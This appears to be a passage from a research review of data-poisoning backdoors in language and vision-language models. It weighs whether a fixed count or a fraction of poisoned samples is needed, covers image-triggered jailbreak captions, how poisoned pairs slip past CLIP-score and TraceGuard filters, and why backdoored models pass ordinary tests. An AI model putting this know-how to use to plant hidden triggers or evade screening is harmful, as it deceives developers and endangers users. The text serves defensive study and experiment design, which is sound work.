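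The fraction did matter for keeping the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5, which gave harmful answers without the trigger about 15% of the time after tuning on 1,000 samples, but almost never after tuning on 2,500. In these two cases, more clean data made the backdoor less likely to activate without the trigger but did not remove it.

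Poisoning during pretraining also looks less effective when the backdoor has to survive later training. Hu and colleagues tested agents that had gone through three rounds of clean training after pretraining, which can weaken a backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the weaker trigger, about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the text) gave a success rate of 20.0%, about 50,000 gave 0.8%, and 2,500 gave 1.4%. Each test prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

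The attack almost disappeared even with ten times as many documents as in the best-known result. These were single runs, and the tiny rise at the lowest dose is probably noise. Hu and colleagues also used the same amount of text throughout, so the drop could reflect the count or the fraction. But the comparison makes it unwise to treat 250 as the number of documents needed to compromise a finished assistant. Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger, which appeared naturally in the user's request, gave a success rate of 92.7% at the same 0.1% dose. The choice of trigger can evidently matter as much as a large change in dose.

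*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), a smaller replication with a different goal, used 100 poisoned samples to make models repeat proprietary training examples almost word for word. As the tuning set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 samples, the rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% in one test and between 6.0% and 6.3% in another. This looks like a fixed-count effect, but 100 poisoned samples may have been too many for the test to show whether clean data weakens the attack. In a larger model, 50 poisoned samples worked as well as 100 (8.84% against 8.44%), so adding a moderate amount of clean data probably wouldn't make much difference either.

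### Why clean data may dilute so little

Part of the explanation may lie in how training works. A model updates its weights after each batch, using the average over the batch's samples. In a batch of 32, a poisoned sample has a weight of 1/32, whether the dataset contains a thousand samples or a million. If the learning rate is η and the batch size is b, the total push from k poisoned samples in one pass is roughly proportional to

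k · η / b

and the size of the dataset does not appear in it. Clean samples can weaken the backdoor only by undoing some of what the model has learned, and samples that have nothing to do with the trigger may do this slowly.

This simple account fits the strong effect of the learning rate. It also suggests that the fraction might matter again if a developer increased the batch size b in proportion to the dataset size n, because the push would then be proportional to k/n, the poisoned fraction. Modern training methods rescale their updates, so the real effect would match this proportion less closely. The published fixed-count experiments do not test this case directly.

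The fraction also matters more if training continues until the model fits the whole dataset as well as it can. The model then minimises an average loss,

(1 − p) · (loss on clean data) + p · (loss on poisoned data)

where only the fraction p appears. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a case of this kind mathematically. Their model is a single artificial neuron that separates two groups of data points. The attacker adds a trigger of a certain strength to some points in one group and gives them the wrong label. The question is how strong the trigger has to be as the poisoned fraction gets smaller.

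The trigger strength an attacker needs depends on the fraction of the data poisoned, p, and on whether the neuron can learn a new feature, meaning a pattern in the input to which it responds. If its features are fixed, the necessary strength scales as p^(−1/2), so poisoning a hundredth as much of the data requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn to detect the trigger, the strength scales as p^(−1/4), and the same reduction requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Tests on three sets of small images, with 1% to 36% of the data poisoned, gave curves close to these predictions.

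Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible mechanism behind the fixed-count result, but it can account for only part of that result. In their model, a smaller poisoned fraction still requires a stronger trigger, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger at every dataset size and saw hardly any loss of effectiveness. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, so it includes no poison count. It explains why networks that learn features are easier to poison than older theory predicted, but not why the number of poisoned samples needed should stay nearly constant.

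### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data sometimes strengthens the effect of poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another model's output even when the text doesn't show them. Every request in the poisoned data mentioned the same user name, which served as the trigger.

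After training on 5,000 of these poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the name appeared and never when it did not. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still had no effect, so longer training does not explain the difference. The count also mattered, because the model still needed about 500 poisoned lists when the clean ones were included.

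They found the same pattern in a small image classifier. They poisoned its training data with 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and labelled as 7. They then put the patch on other digits, which had never been poisoned, to see whether the classifier had learned a general rule. It called 9.8% of them a 7. After they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. The same number of clean examples of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

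In the poisoned data, the trigger always appears together with the same kind of task. The model can't tell which of the two goes with the unusual behaviour, and linking it to the task may take a smaller change to the weights. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out that explanation and leave the trigger as the only one. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

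L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_c is the number of clean samples and q, also between 0 and 1, is their similarity to the poisoned task. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values they chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned samples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean samples raises it to 76%. With the same clean data, 500 poisoned samples give 25% and 50 give 3%.

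As the number of matched clean samples grows, the last term in the formula vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + c/k), which depends on the number of poisoned samples but not on their fraction. This is a theoretical argument for the fixed-count rule, at least for behaviours of this kind.

The formula also suggests another reading of the fine-tuning experiments on refusals. In those experiments, the refusals were the closest match to the poisoned samples because they answered the same kind of request without the trigger. Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues always used as many refusals as poisoned samples. If the harmless instructions count as unrelated data, n_c equals k, so the experimental design makes L depend only on k. The near-constant count might then partly result from matching the two numbers. Adding refusals in proportion to the dataset size would test this and, according to the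 formula, would strengthen the backdoor.

There are good reasons not to extrapolate the model that far. It leaves out the training method and does not account for why Gemma3-4B learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. In the experiments, adding more clean lists eventually weakened the backdoor again, once batches averaged less than one poisoned sample. Most realistic attacks would be in that range. The jailbreak and gibberish backdoors survived there, perhaps because their poisoned samples showed the behaviour directly and taught it more strongly than number lists could.

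Clarke and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which clean data did weaken the poison. In one, an attack on the human preference ratings used to train a model failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. In another, which involved hidden traits like the German one, replacing a quarter of the data with output from an unaffected model nearly eliminated the effect. There, the clean data contradicted the poison because no trigger marked when each applied. The strongest evidence for a fixed count comes from backdoors, where the model can learn both the clean and the poisoned behaviour.

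## Should the fixed-count result hold for image–caption poisons?

The fixed-count result probably should hold for image–caption poisons if the model can easily recognise the trigger and the developer trains on the whole dataset a fixed number of times. Adding clean pairs then doesn't change how many times the model trains on the poisoned ones. The poisoned fraction of the dataset should matter more if training stops after a fixed number of steps, if clean pairs contradict the poison, or if the model forgets a poisoned pair before training ends. No published VLM experiment appears to have varied the poison count and the dataset size independently, so the argument rests on arithmetic, theory about much simpler models, and indirect evidence.

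### Why the published curves fit both explanations

Let k₅₀ be the number of poisoned samples an attack needs for 50% success, and suppose it grows with the dataset as

k₅₀ = A · n^θ

where A and θ are constants. If θ = 0, the attacker needs the same number of samples however large the dataset is. If θ = 1, the attacker needs a fixed share of it. An experiment on one dataset size gives one value of k₅₀, and any θ can match that value with a suitable A. The four doses in *ImgTrojan* all belong to a training set of 9,198 pairs, so they carry no information about θ.

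Later VLM studies have the same limitation. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three image triggers on LLaVA-7B succeeded at least 98.8% of the time when half the data was poisoned, and never when 0.1% was. Only the proportion of poisoned samples was varied, so the count fell by a factor of 500 along with the fraction. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacks preference tuning, a later stage that trains a model to favour one answer over another, and it also reports the amount of poisoned data as a rate.

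*Phantasia* (2026), a study of backdoors whose false answers fit the picture, varied the amount of tuning data from 1,000 to 5,000 samples. Between 1,000 and 3,000 samples, the attack's success rate rose only from 20.42% to 20.51% on image descriptions and from 73.07% to 73.27% on questions about images. But the paper calls the same quantity both "finetuning samples" and "poisoned samples", so the number of poisoned samples apparently grew with the dataset. The flat results could mean that success depends on the poisoned fraction, if that fraction stayed constant, but they fit a dependence on the poisoned count equally well if 1,000 samples were already more than enough.

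Even a study that varies both needs a wide range of sizes. Suppose researchers can estimate k₅₀ only to within a factor of two at each end of the range. Their estimate of θ could then be wrong by as much as

ln 4 / ln(n₂/n₁)

where n₁ and n₂ are the smallest and largest datasets. For a hundredfold range, the error is at most 0.3, which is small enough to tell 0 from 1. For the two OpenFlamingo tuning sets in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks*, of roughly 23,000 and 350,000 samples, it is about 0.5, and those sets also differed in content. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results, over a hundredfold range, implies a θ of about 0.04.

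### When the count should decide

If a model makes E passes over a dataset, it trains on poisoned samples kE times. With a learning rate of η and batches of b samples, the total push from the poison is roughly proportional to

η · k · E / b

A larger dataset means more updates, but the extra updates contain no extra poison.

The text-only experiments met these conditions. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for one pass with batches of 32, so training took about 31 updates on 1,000 samples and 3,125 on 100,000. Twenty poisoned samples supplied twenty exposures in both cases, each with the same weight. The fixed-count result therefore depends partly on letting the number of updates grow with the data, which is common in instruction tuning. LLaVA's developers also set the length of training in passes over the data.

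A learning rate that falls during training shouldn't change the fixed-count result if the developer spreads the decline over the whole run, because randomly placed samples then get the same average rate at every dataset size. Souly and colleagues repeated the Llama tests with a steadily falling rate and got similar results. With only one poisoned sample, though, the effect depends heavily on when that sample appears. If it appears in the last tenth of a single pass, the learning rate is below a tenth of its peak and the sample has very little effect. Results should therefore vary more from run to run with one poisoned image than with twenty, and extra passes should reduce that variation.

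Two attacks that poison the same fraction of the data can also deliver different doses, because exposure differs. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) describes a 1% setting with 50 poisoned samples and 5,000 clean ones, trained for three passes in batches of 4. In *BackdoorVLM*, 1% means 200 poisoned samples among about 20,000 clean ones, trained for two passes in batches of 128. kE/b (poisoned samples times passes, divided by batch size) is therefore 37.5 in the first paper and 3.1 in *BackdoorVLM*, a twelvefold difference, even though the first used a quarter as many poisoned samples. The learning rates also differed, and modern optimisers rescale each update, so this ratio doesn't translate directly into attack strength.

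### When the fraction should matter

**Training for a fixed number of steps.** A developer with a limited budget may stop after S updates, whatever the size of the dataset. The model has then trained on S · b samples, and the expected number of poisoned exposures is

S · b · k / n

which is S · b · p. Only the fraction matters. Suppose an attacker plants 100 pairs in a dataset the size of FineVision, with 24 million samples, and a developer trains on as many samples as LLaVA-1.5's tuning set contains. The model meets about 2.8 of the 100 pairs on average. If the attacker had planted a single pair, the model would have about a 3% chance of ever seeing it. Choosing a random subset of a large dataset has the same effect.

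**Contradiction.** Clean samples can also give a different answer to the same input. Suppose the attacker's image appears j times with the false caption and c times with a true one. A model that fits these samples as well as possible would produce the false caption with probability

j / (j + c)

With one false caption and four true ones, this is 20%. The figure could be lower if the model always chooses the most likely next word, because a majority of true captions might then keep the false one from appearing at all. It could also be higher, since true captions may start in many different ways while copies of a false caption all start the same way.

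If copies with true captions become more common as a dataset grows, the attacker needs more false captions, and the fraction rule applies again. The same is true of naturally occurring triggers. If 0.1% of clean images contain the trigger object, a dataset the size of LLaVA-1.5's has about 665 contradicting samples and one the size of FineVision has 24,000. An artificial patch doesn't occur in clean images, so they don't contradict the poison. In the number-list experiments of Clarke and colleagues, clean samples without the trigger strengthened the poison's effect.

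The published designs don't test this kind of growth. *Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* includes settings with clean samples related in meaning to the poison, but their number scales with the poison count, with 50 related samples for 50 poisoned ones. The number of refusals in the Llama experiments also scaled with the poison count.

Some attacks depend on the fraction of poisoned data because they work by opposing clean training. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) tried to make models reveal private records that the attacker had never seen. Their poison lowers the probability of alternatives close to the secret, while ordinary training raises the probability of the secret. They treat the effective weight of the poison as proportional to the ratio of poisoned to benign samples. The attack leaked up to 83% of the targeted secrets from VLMs, but it aims to make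 models memorise someone else's data, so the amount of poison it needs is weak evidence of how much it takes to weaken refusals.

**Forgetting.** A larger dataset leaves more clean samples between one poisoned sample and the next. In shuffled data the average gap is about n/k samples. Suppose each exposure adds u to the strength of the backdoor, and each clean sample then erases a small share λ of it. After a long run, the strength just after an exposure settles at

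u / (1 − e^(−λn/k))

When the gaps are short, the strength levels off close to u · k/(λn), or u · p/λ, after roughly 1/λ samples, so it depends on the poisoned fraction. In a run much shorter than 1/λ samples, little fades and the strength is about u · k · E, so it depends on the poison count. When the gaps are much longer than 1/λ, almost all of the effect fades before the next exposure, and the remaining strength depends on how close to the end of training the last poisoned sample came.

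The evidence on how quickly backdoors fade is mixed. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's tuning, training on 100,000 clean samples afterward reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. In their shuffled tests, the gaps between poisoned samples were much shorter (about 5,000 samples when 20 of 100,000 were poisoned), so those datasets may have been too small for forgetting to matter. Their pretraining experiments are better evidence for the fixed-count result. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, one appeared about every billion tokens, but the model still learned to write gibberish.

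They also poisoned Pythia at three points in its pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, holding the learning rate constant. All three versions learned the language-switching backdoor after about four poisoned batches, so the amount of clean data before the poison made no visible difference. Training on clean data afterwards reduced the backdoor's success roughly logarithmically, so each further drop took far more data than the last. If forgetting generally works this way, the formula above overstates how much a very large dataset hinders the attacker.

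The closest test on a VLM is in *ImgTrojan*, where Tao and colleagues took models poisoned with 92 images and tuned them on 10,000 clean instruction samples. Success with the role-reversal text fell from 83.5% to 20.3%, but success with the fictional-character text rose from 28.1% to 39.6%. They suggest that the clean tuning improved the model's conversation and made it less likely to refuse. Since success also depends on how readily the model complies, these figures can't show whether the memory itself faded. In a single pass over 24 million samples, the memory of one pair would have to survive 12 million later samples on average, about 1,200 times as many as in this test.

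### What theory predicts

For a trigger of fixed strength, the analysis by Seddik and Seddik predicts the fraction rule. In their linear model, attack success approaches

ASR = Φ( −d + ((1 + 2d²)/d) · e/(e + 2) ), with e = p · t²

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, d is the distance from each class to the midpoint between the two classes, t is the strength of the trigger, and p is the poisoned share of one class. Both d and t are in units of the data's natural spread. If d = 2, accuracy on clean data is 97.7%, and a trigger of about t = 23 gives 90% success with 100 poisoned samples in a class of 10,000. With the same trigger and the same 100 poisoned samples, the formula gives 15% success if the class grows to 100,000 samples and 3% if it grows to a million. With no poison, success is 2%.

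Their model with a learned feature depends on p · t⁴ instead, so at a given trigger strength the fraction still decides.

These predictions reflect the models' limitations. A single neuron can't fit both the clean and the poisoned data well, so it mostly fits the larger group. A more flexible model can fit both. The best possible classifier for the same data would need a trigger strength of about 4.6 for 90% success when 1% of the data is poisoned, and about 5.8 when 0.01% is. Diluting the poison a hundredfold would therefore require a trigger only about 1.3 times as strong, compared with 10 or 3.2 times as strong in Seddik and Seddik's models.

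Bayes' rule shows why. When an ideal model receives an input with the trigger, the odds that the poisoned answer is the right one are

odds = k/(n − k) × L

where L is how many times likelier the model's view of the input is with the trigger than without it. Growth in n lowers the first factor, but a large L can outweigh it. Suppose a frozen encoder detects a patch only faintly, so that L = 1,000. At a fraction of 1%, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of the poisoned answer. At 0.01%, they are 10 to 1 against. For one memorised image, L has to exceed about 9,200 in the *ImgTrojan* training set and 24 million in FineVision. An exact match across the encoder's whole grid of features could easily exceed both.

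This suggests the count rule and the fraction rule may both be right, but for different triggers. A text phrase or a unique image should lose little effectiveness as clean data grows, while a faint pattern could lose much of it.

A result on single-sample attacks leads to a similar conclusion. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one poisoned sample can implant a backdoor even if the attacker has never seen the clean data. For a linear classifier, the attack is very likely to succeed if the sample's size r satisfies

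r > ½ · ( nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C) )

R is the maximum size of a clean sample, C is the weight that training gives to errors, and τ is the upper limit on how closely any clean sample points in the direction of the poison. If no clean sample points in that direction, τ is zero and the condition simplifies to r > 1/√C, which doesn't depend on n. If there is some overlap, the required size grows in proportion to n, so one sample is still enough only if the attacker makes it stronger as n grows.

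The condition also assumes that training sums the errors on all samples. If training averages them, C shrinks as 1/n, and the required size grows as √n even without overlap. For a single sample, p = 1/n, so this matches the p^(−1/2) scaling that Seddik and Seddik found for their linear model. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and far weaker samples were enough for Peinemann and colleagues on real datasets. Still, an attacker can't make an image–caption pair arbitrarily strong, because pixel values have limits.

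Peinemann and colleagues also review earlier theory, which is similarly divided. Two bounds get worse in proportion to 1/p. Another requires only a constant number of poisoned samples, but it applies to models with spare capacity, meaning more dimensions than the clean data uses. A VLM with billions of weights probably has such capacity during tuning, but none of these theorems covers such a model.

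### What is different about VLMs

A frozen vision encoder helps an attacker who relies on one particular image. The encoder produces the same features for that image throughout training, so the language model can link the text to a stable cue. If the developer also trains the encoder, its features shift, and a link learned early may no longer match the image by the end. A larger dataset gives the features more time to shift. Training the encoder could instead help an attacker who uses a patch, because the encoder can learn to detect the patch and so raise L. In *BackdoorVLM*, training the encoder helped the patch with one difficult target, but only at one dataset size.

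There is little sign so far that the fraction rule applies to LoRA. It could apply, because LoRA's few added weights have to fit more clean data as the dataset grows and might run out of room for the poison. But Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's service very likely tunes GPT-3.5 with a LoRA-like method, and the count rule held on that service up to 100,000 samples. In *BackdoorVLM*, at 5% poison, a patch made LLaVA describe a completely different picture in 93.6% of tests with LoRA, against 59.5% when all the weights of the language model and projector were trainable. The two methods may have needed different learning rates, so LoRA itself may not explain the difference.

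*ImgTrojan* is unclear about whether it used full tuning or LoRA. Its main text describes updating all layers of the language model, but Tao and colleagues list their use of LoRA among the study's limitations. They obtained the one-image result with only one of these methods, and the other could need a different number of poisoned pairs.

The mix of training data may affect recall of the jailbreak text and obedience to it differently. Text-only conversations contain no images, so adding more of them shouldn't interfere with recall, but they may contain refusals, which work against obedience. If a developer expands the safety data along with everything else, obedience could weaken as n grows even if the model still recalls the text perfectly. *ImgTrojan* did not test this because its training set consisted entirely of image descriptions.

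Mixtures can also favour the attacker. Developers sometimes repeat a small source to give it more weight. If they use a source five times in a run, the model trains on each poisoned pair in it five times, but it may never train on a poisoned pair from a lightly sampled source. Two attackers who plant the same number of pairs in the same collection could therefore deliver very different doses.

True captions on other copies of a poisoned image probably weaken the memorised pair, but published tests only approximate this case. Tao and colleagues combined the jailbreak text with the image's original description in one caption. At 92 images, the success rate for the role-reversal text fell from 83.5% to 48.6% when the description came first and to 17.1% when it came last. The description may have made the model recall the jailbreak text less reliably, or it may have reduced the text's effect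 once recalled. An attacker can avoid duplicates by using a photograph that has never been online, but this doesn't help if a developer adds a generated description to the existing caption.

The count rule seems likely to hold for teaching a model to recall a text from a unique image, but less likely to hold for a faint patch with a frozen encoder. It is least clear whether the rule holds for making the model obey the recalled text, because the opposing data may grow with the rest of the training set.

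### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle the main question by tuning one VLM on sets of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 samples, all drawn at random from the same source. They would test each set with 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 poisoned samples, and the largest set with 10,000 as well. The batch size, the number of passes and the shape of the learning-rate schedule would stay the same. They would run the series twice, once with a memorised image as the trigger and once with a patch. In the first series, all the poisoned samples in a run would share one image, so that a higher count would not also mean more triggers, as it did in *ImgTrojan*.

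The next table shows what each explanation predicts if 100 poisoned samples give 50% success in the smallest set.

| Success depends on | k₅₀ at n = 10,000, one pass | k₅₀ at n = 1,000,000, one pass | k₅₀ at n = 1,000,000, stopped after 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of exposures | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Poison fraction | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Exposures, reduced by forgetting or contradiction | 100 | Between 100 and 10,000 | 10,000 |

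Only the middle column of results distinguishes the explanations. If every model received the same number of updates, all the explanations would predict the same result, even though the comparison may seem fairer. This is because the first 10,000 samples of a shuffled large dataset look just like a small dataset with the same fraction of poison.

Each combination would need at least five training runs, with a different trigger image in each run of the memorised-image series. More runs would help near the threshold, where Pallakonda and colleagues found large differences between random seeds. At five runs per combination, each series would involve 80 runs and about 33 million training samples, roughly 49 times the size of LLaVA-1.5's tuning set. That is expensive for a small university group but not for a large laboratory.

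The poison-free runs must cover every dataset size, because harmless tuning can change refusals by different amounts as the data grows. Two judges should label every answer, and people should read the answers the judges disagree on, since the two judges' labels in *ImgTrojan* implied opposite slopes. The researchers should also record how often the model reproduces the planted text, to separate forgetting from refusal. A simple text comparison can measure this without a judge.

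If the count rule holds, further runs could test its limits by adding true captions for the trigger image, or refusals of harmful requests, in proportion to n. A θ that stays near zero in the main runs but rises in these would mean that more data protects a model only if it contradicts the poison.

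## What does a small count mean for screening data and repairing models?

If clean data does little to dilute a poison, a larger dataset offers little protection. The developer has to keep poisoned samples out of the training set, block the trigger when someone uses it, or remove the backdoor with further training. A small count weakens screening most, because an attack that needs only one poisoned sample succeeds whenever the filter misses one.

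### Can an outsider place a few pairs?

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. According to Souly and colleagues, this would poison about 0.27% of DOLMA, a public dataset for pretraining language models. The same share of Souly and colleagues' largest training set would be about 700 million tokens, nearly 1,700 times the text in the 250 documents that taught their models to write gibberish. An attacker who needs only that much text could still succeed if almost every attempt to insert it failed. For image–text data, *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Carlini and colleagues' paper as evidence that attackers have practical ways to alter web-hosted datasets.

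Newer training recipes in which a model rewrites the captions may remove the planted text, but the captioning model could itself be poisoned. Tao and colleagues warn that a poisoned VLM could pass the attack on to smaller models that learn from its output, though they did not test this. A captioning model with a memorised-image backdoor would write the planted text only if it were given the trigger image to describe.

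Instruction tuning gives an outsider a more direct route, since collections such as FineVision leave existing captions as they are. An attacker could also infiltrate the contractors who sell tuning data to developers, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less. Souly's and Tao's teams both poisoned their own copies of the data rather than carrying out a complete attack, so their experiments show what a planted sample can do but not how often one would reach a real model.

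### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a filter catches each poisoned sample with probability r, independently of the others. If the data contains k poisoned samples, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − r^k

Tao and colleagues use this formula to argue that even a very good filter is not enough. With r = 0.99 and k = 100, the chance that at least one poisoned pair gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. This defeats the developer only if one pair is enough for the attack to work. The next table compares that case with an attack that needs 20 pairs to get through, roughly the number that gave a text-only Llama model a 50% ASR.

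| Poisoned samples in the data (k) | Average survivors | Chance that at least 1 survives | Chance that at least 20 survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% | Almost 0% |
| 250 | 2.5 | 91.9% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 20 | Over 99.9% | 53% |

A filter that removes 99% of poisoned samples would leave an average of 2.5 out of 250. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, so this filter would have stopped it. The attacker would have to plant 25,000 documents for an average of 250 to remain in the data.

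The assumption of independence is doubtful, because poisoned samples often share a text or a trigger, so a filter that catches one will tend to catch the others. In the extreme case, it catches all 100 samples 99% of the time and misses all 100 the other 1%. The chance that the filter fails to stop the attack then falls from 63.4% to 1% if the attack needs only one surviving sample, but rises from almost nothing to 1% if it needs 20.

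Screening also removes good data. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean samples discards 10,000 from a set of a million. If f is this false-alarm rate and n the size of the dataset, the share of flagged samples that are really poisoned is

r·k / ( r·k + f·(n − k) )

With 100 poisoned samples in a million, about one flagged sample in 100 is poisoned. With the same 100 in a set of 24 million, the size of FineVision, it is about one in 2,400. As the dataset grows, a reviewer who checks flagged samples by hand has to read more of them to find each poisoned one. If attackers needed to poison a fixed fraction of the data, the number of poisoned samples would grow with the dataset, and the share of flagged samples that are poisoned would stay the same.

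Discarding everything the filter flags means nobody has to read the flagged pairs. Losing a random 1% of the data would probably do little harm, but filters don't choose at random. Even with a low overall false-alarm rate, a filter can remove much of one kind of image or text.

### How existing filters did

Tao and colleagues tested two automatic filters on their poisoned pairs. One used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image and rejected pairs that scored below 0.3, a common cut-off for web data. It let 78.07% of the poisoned pairs through. At that rate, about 72 of 92 poisoned pairs would reach the model. On average, a poisoned pair scored only 0.028 lower than the original pair, with a standard deviation of 0.038, so the score is little help in telling whether someone has poisoned a pair.

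This test used a less effective variant of the standard poisoned pairs, so the 78.07% does not estimate how many standard pairs would pass.

The other filter was a reward model, which scores how good a text is as an answer. Clean pairs scored between −2.55 and 7.73, pairs with the fictional-character text between −2.96 and 1.54, and pairs with the role-reversal text between −4.10 and 0.11. A cut-off just above 1.54 would have removed every poisoned pair, along with all the clean pairs below it. A cut-off at −2.55 would have kept all the clean pairs but missed any poisoned pair that scored higher. Tao and colleagues report only the highest and lowest scores, so readers cannot work out how much clean data would be lost in removing a given share of the poisoned pairs.

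Neither filter checks for the most obvious sign of this poison, a caption that gives instructions to a model. Tao and colleagues took both jailbreak texts from a public website, so a search for known jailbreaks would probably have found them. They suggest having a safety-trained VLM inspect the data, which would take more computation.

Similarity scoring does much better against some other attacks. Li and colleagues tested it on 19 attacks on models that process images and text, and it removed an average of 36.5% of the poisoned samples and 4.6% of the clean ones. It caught 96.6% of the samples from *VL-Trojan*, which pairs images with false answers, but only 7.6% of those from *CBV*, which leaves the captions true. A filter that uses a VLM to check whether the text agrees with the image removed an average of 46.9% of the poisoned samples, but also 23.0% of the clean ones.

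### Looking for patterns that poisoned samples share

TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues propose, compares pairs with one another instead of judging each alone. They reason that a small group of poisoned samples can change a model only if its members push training in the same direction, and that this should leave a shared pattern in the data. Let κ be the rise in the target behaviour that counts as success, R the part of the rise that no shared pattern explains, and Z the number of patterns. If |R| is smaller than κ, at least one pattern must have an influence of at least

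( κ − |R| ) / ( p · Z )

where p is the poison fraction. A pattern's influence grows with the share of poisoned samples that carry it and with the average effect of those samples on the target behaviour.

The filter does not need to know the poison fraction or train the VLM. It uses a frozen CLIP model to find the ten pairs with the most similar images and the ten with the most similar texts. One of its six measurements, image-to-text support, is

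(1/10) · Σⱼ similarity(textᵢ, textⱼ)

where j runs over the ten pairs whose images are closest to image i. A low value means that the text differs from the texts of similar images. Other measurements record how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard turns the six measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in the most suspicious 10%. It then looks for a group with much higher counts than the rest of the data, adjusts the group using rare phrases that its members share, and removes it.

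Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The filter caught every poisoned sample in 11 attacks and between 90.0% and 99.6% in the other eight. When models were trained on the filtered data, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

One of those eight shows why the number of poisoned samples a filter misses matters more than the percentage it catches. Against ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on the training of CLIP models, the filter removed 91.3% of the poisoned samples, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%, so the remaining samples were evidently enough to sustain the attack. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 900 poisoned samples, which would leave 78. In a separate test, removing only the detected samples left the success rate at 79.0%, while removing all the poisoned samples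 cut it to 1.6%.

At low poison fractions, the TraceGuard filter can find every poisoned sample in one dataset and none in another, even when the attack is the same. In the main test of BadCLIP++, another attack on CLIP, it found them all. The percentages imply that there were 300 in about 100,000 samples, or 0.3%. When Li and colleagues drew new samples to vary the poison fraction, the filter found none at any of the four fractions below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time.

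The way TraceGuard chooses its initial group may put small poison sets at a disadvantage. It maximises

size · ( contrast − 2 )

where size is the group's share of the dataset and contrast is the gap between the average counts inside and outside the group. With five rankings, the contrast can't exceed 5, so even a perfectly separated group of 1% scores at most 0.03. A group ten times as large beats it with a contrast of only 2.31. Later steps can still select a smaller group, but only if its members share a rare phrase or stand out sharply on one of the measurements.

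Li and colleagues cite *ImgTrojan* but did not include it among the 19 attacks. The filter could look for a recurring phrase if the data contained nine or more copies of the same jailbreak text, but it can detect a single poisoned pair only by how far that pair differs from its neighbours. *ImgTrojan*, the best-known image–caption result, is therefore the hardest case for this kind of defence.

TraceGuard also removes clean samples. It discarded 5% to 10% of the samples in poison-free datasets from a single source and 20% of those in one that mixed four sources. In the mixed dataset, it removed 41.4% of the samples from CC3M, the collection that supplied LLaVA's alignment pairs, but only 5.7% of those from another source. Removing 20% of FineVision, which mixes far more sources, would discard 4.8 million samples.

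Two further tests suggest caution about relying on the filter. In the first, changing the CLIP model inside the filter cut detection of BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1%. In the second, Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how the filter worked. For one attack, this lowered detection from 100% to 12.7% without weakening the attack. For BadCLIP++, detection fell to 1%, but the attack's success without any filter also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%.

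The computation needed for filtering looks like a smaller obstacle than Tao and colleagues assumed. The parts of TraceGuard that Li and colleagues timed took between three and four hours on about 590,000 samples. If the running times of those parts kept scaling the same way, 24 million samples would take about four days on the same hardware.

### Why ordinary tests miss the survivors

A developer who has screened the data can still test the finished model, but a test finds a backdoor only if it includes the trigger or something close to it. Souly and colleagues examined a Llama model trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and behaved normally on all those that did not. With a similar but incorrect trigger, it behaved normally 93% of the time, so even a close guess would usually have failed to expose the backdoor.

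Tests of general ability also miss the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that a poisoned version of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean version on eight benchmarks. Poisoning did make Pythia respond more often to near-misses of the trigger, which might have helped a tester find the backdoor. But when they continued training on clean data, this side effect disappeared quickly while the backdoor faded slowly. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find before removing it.

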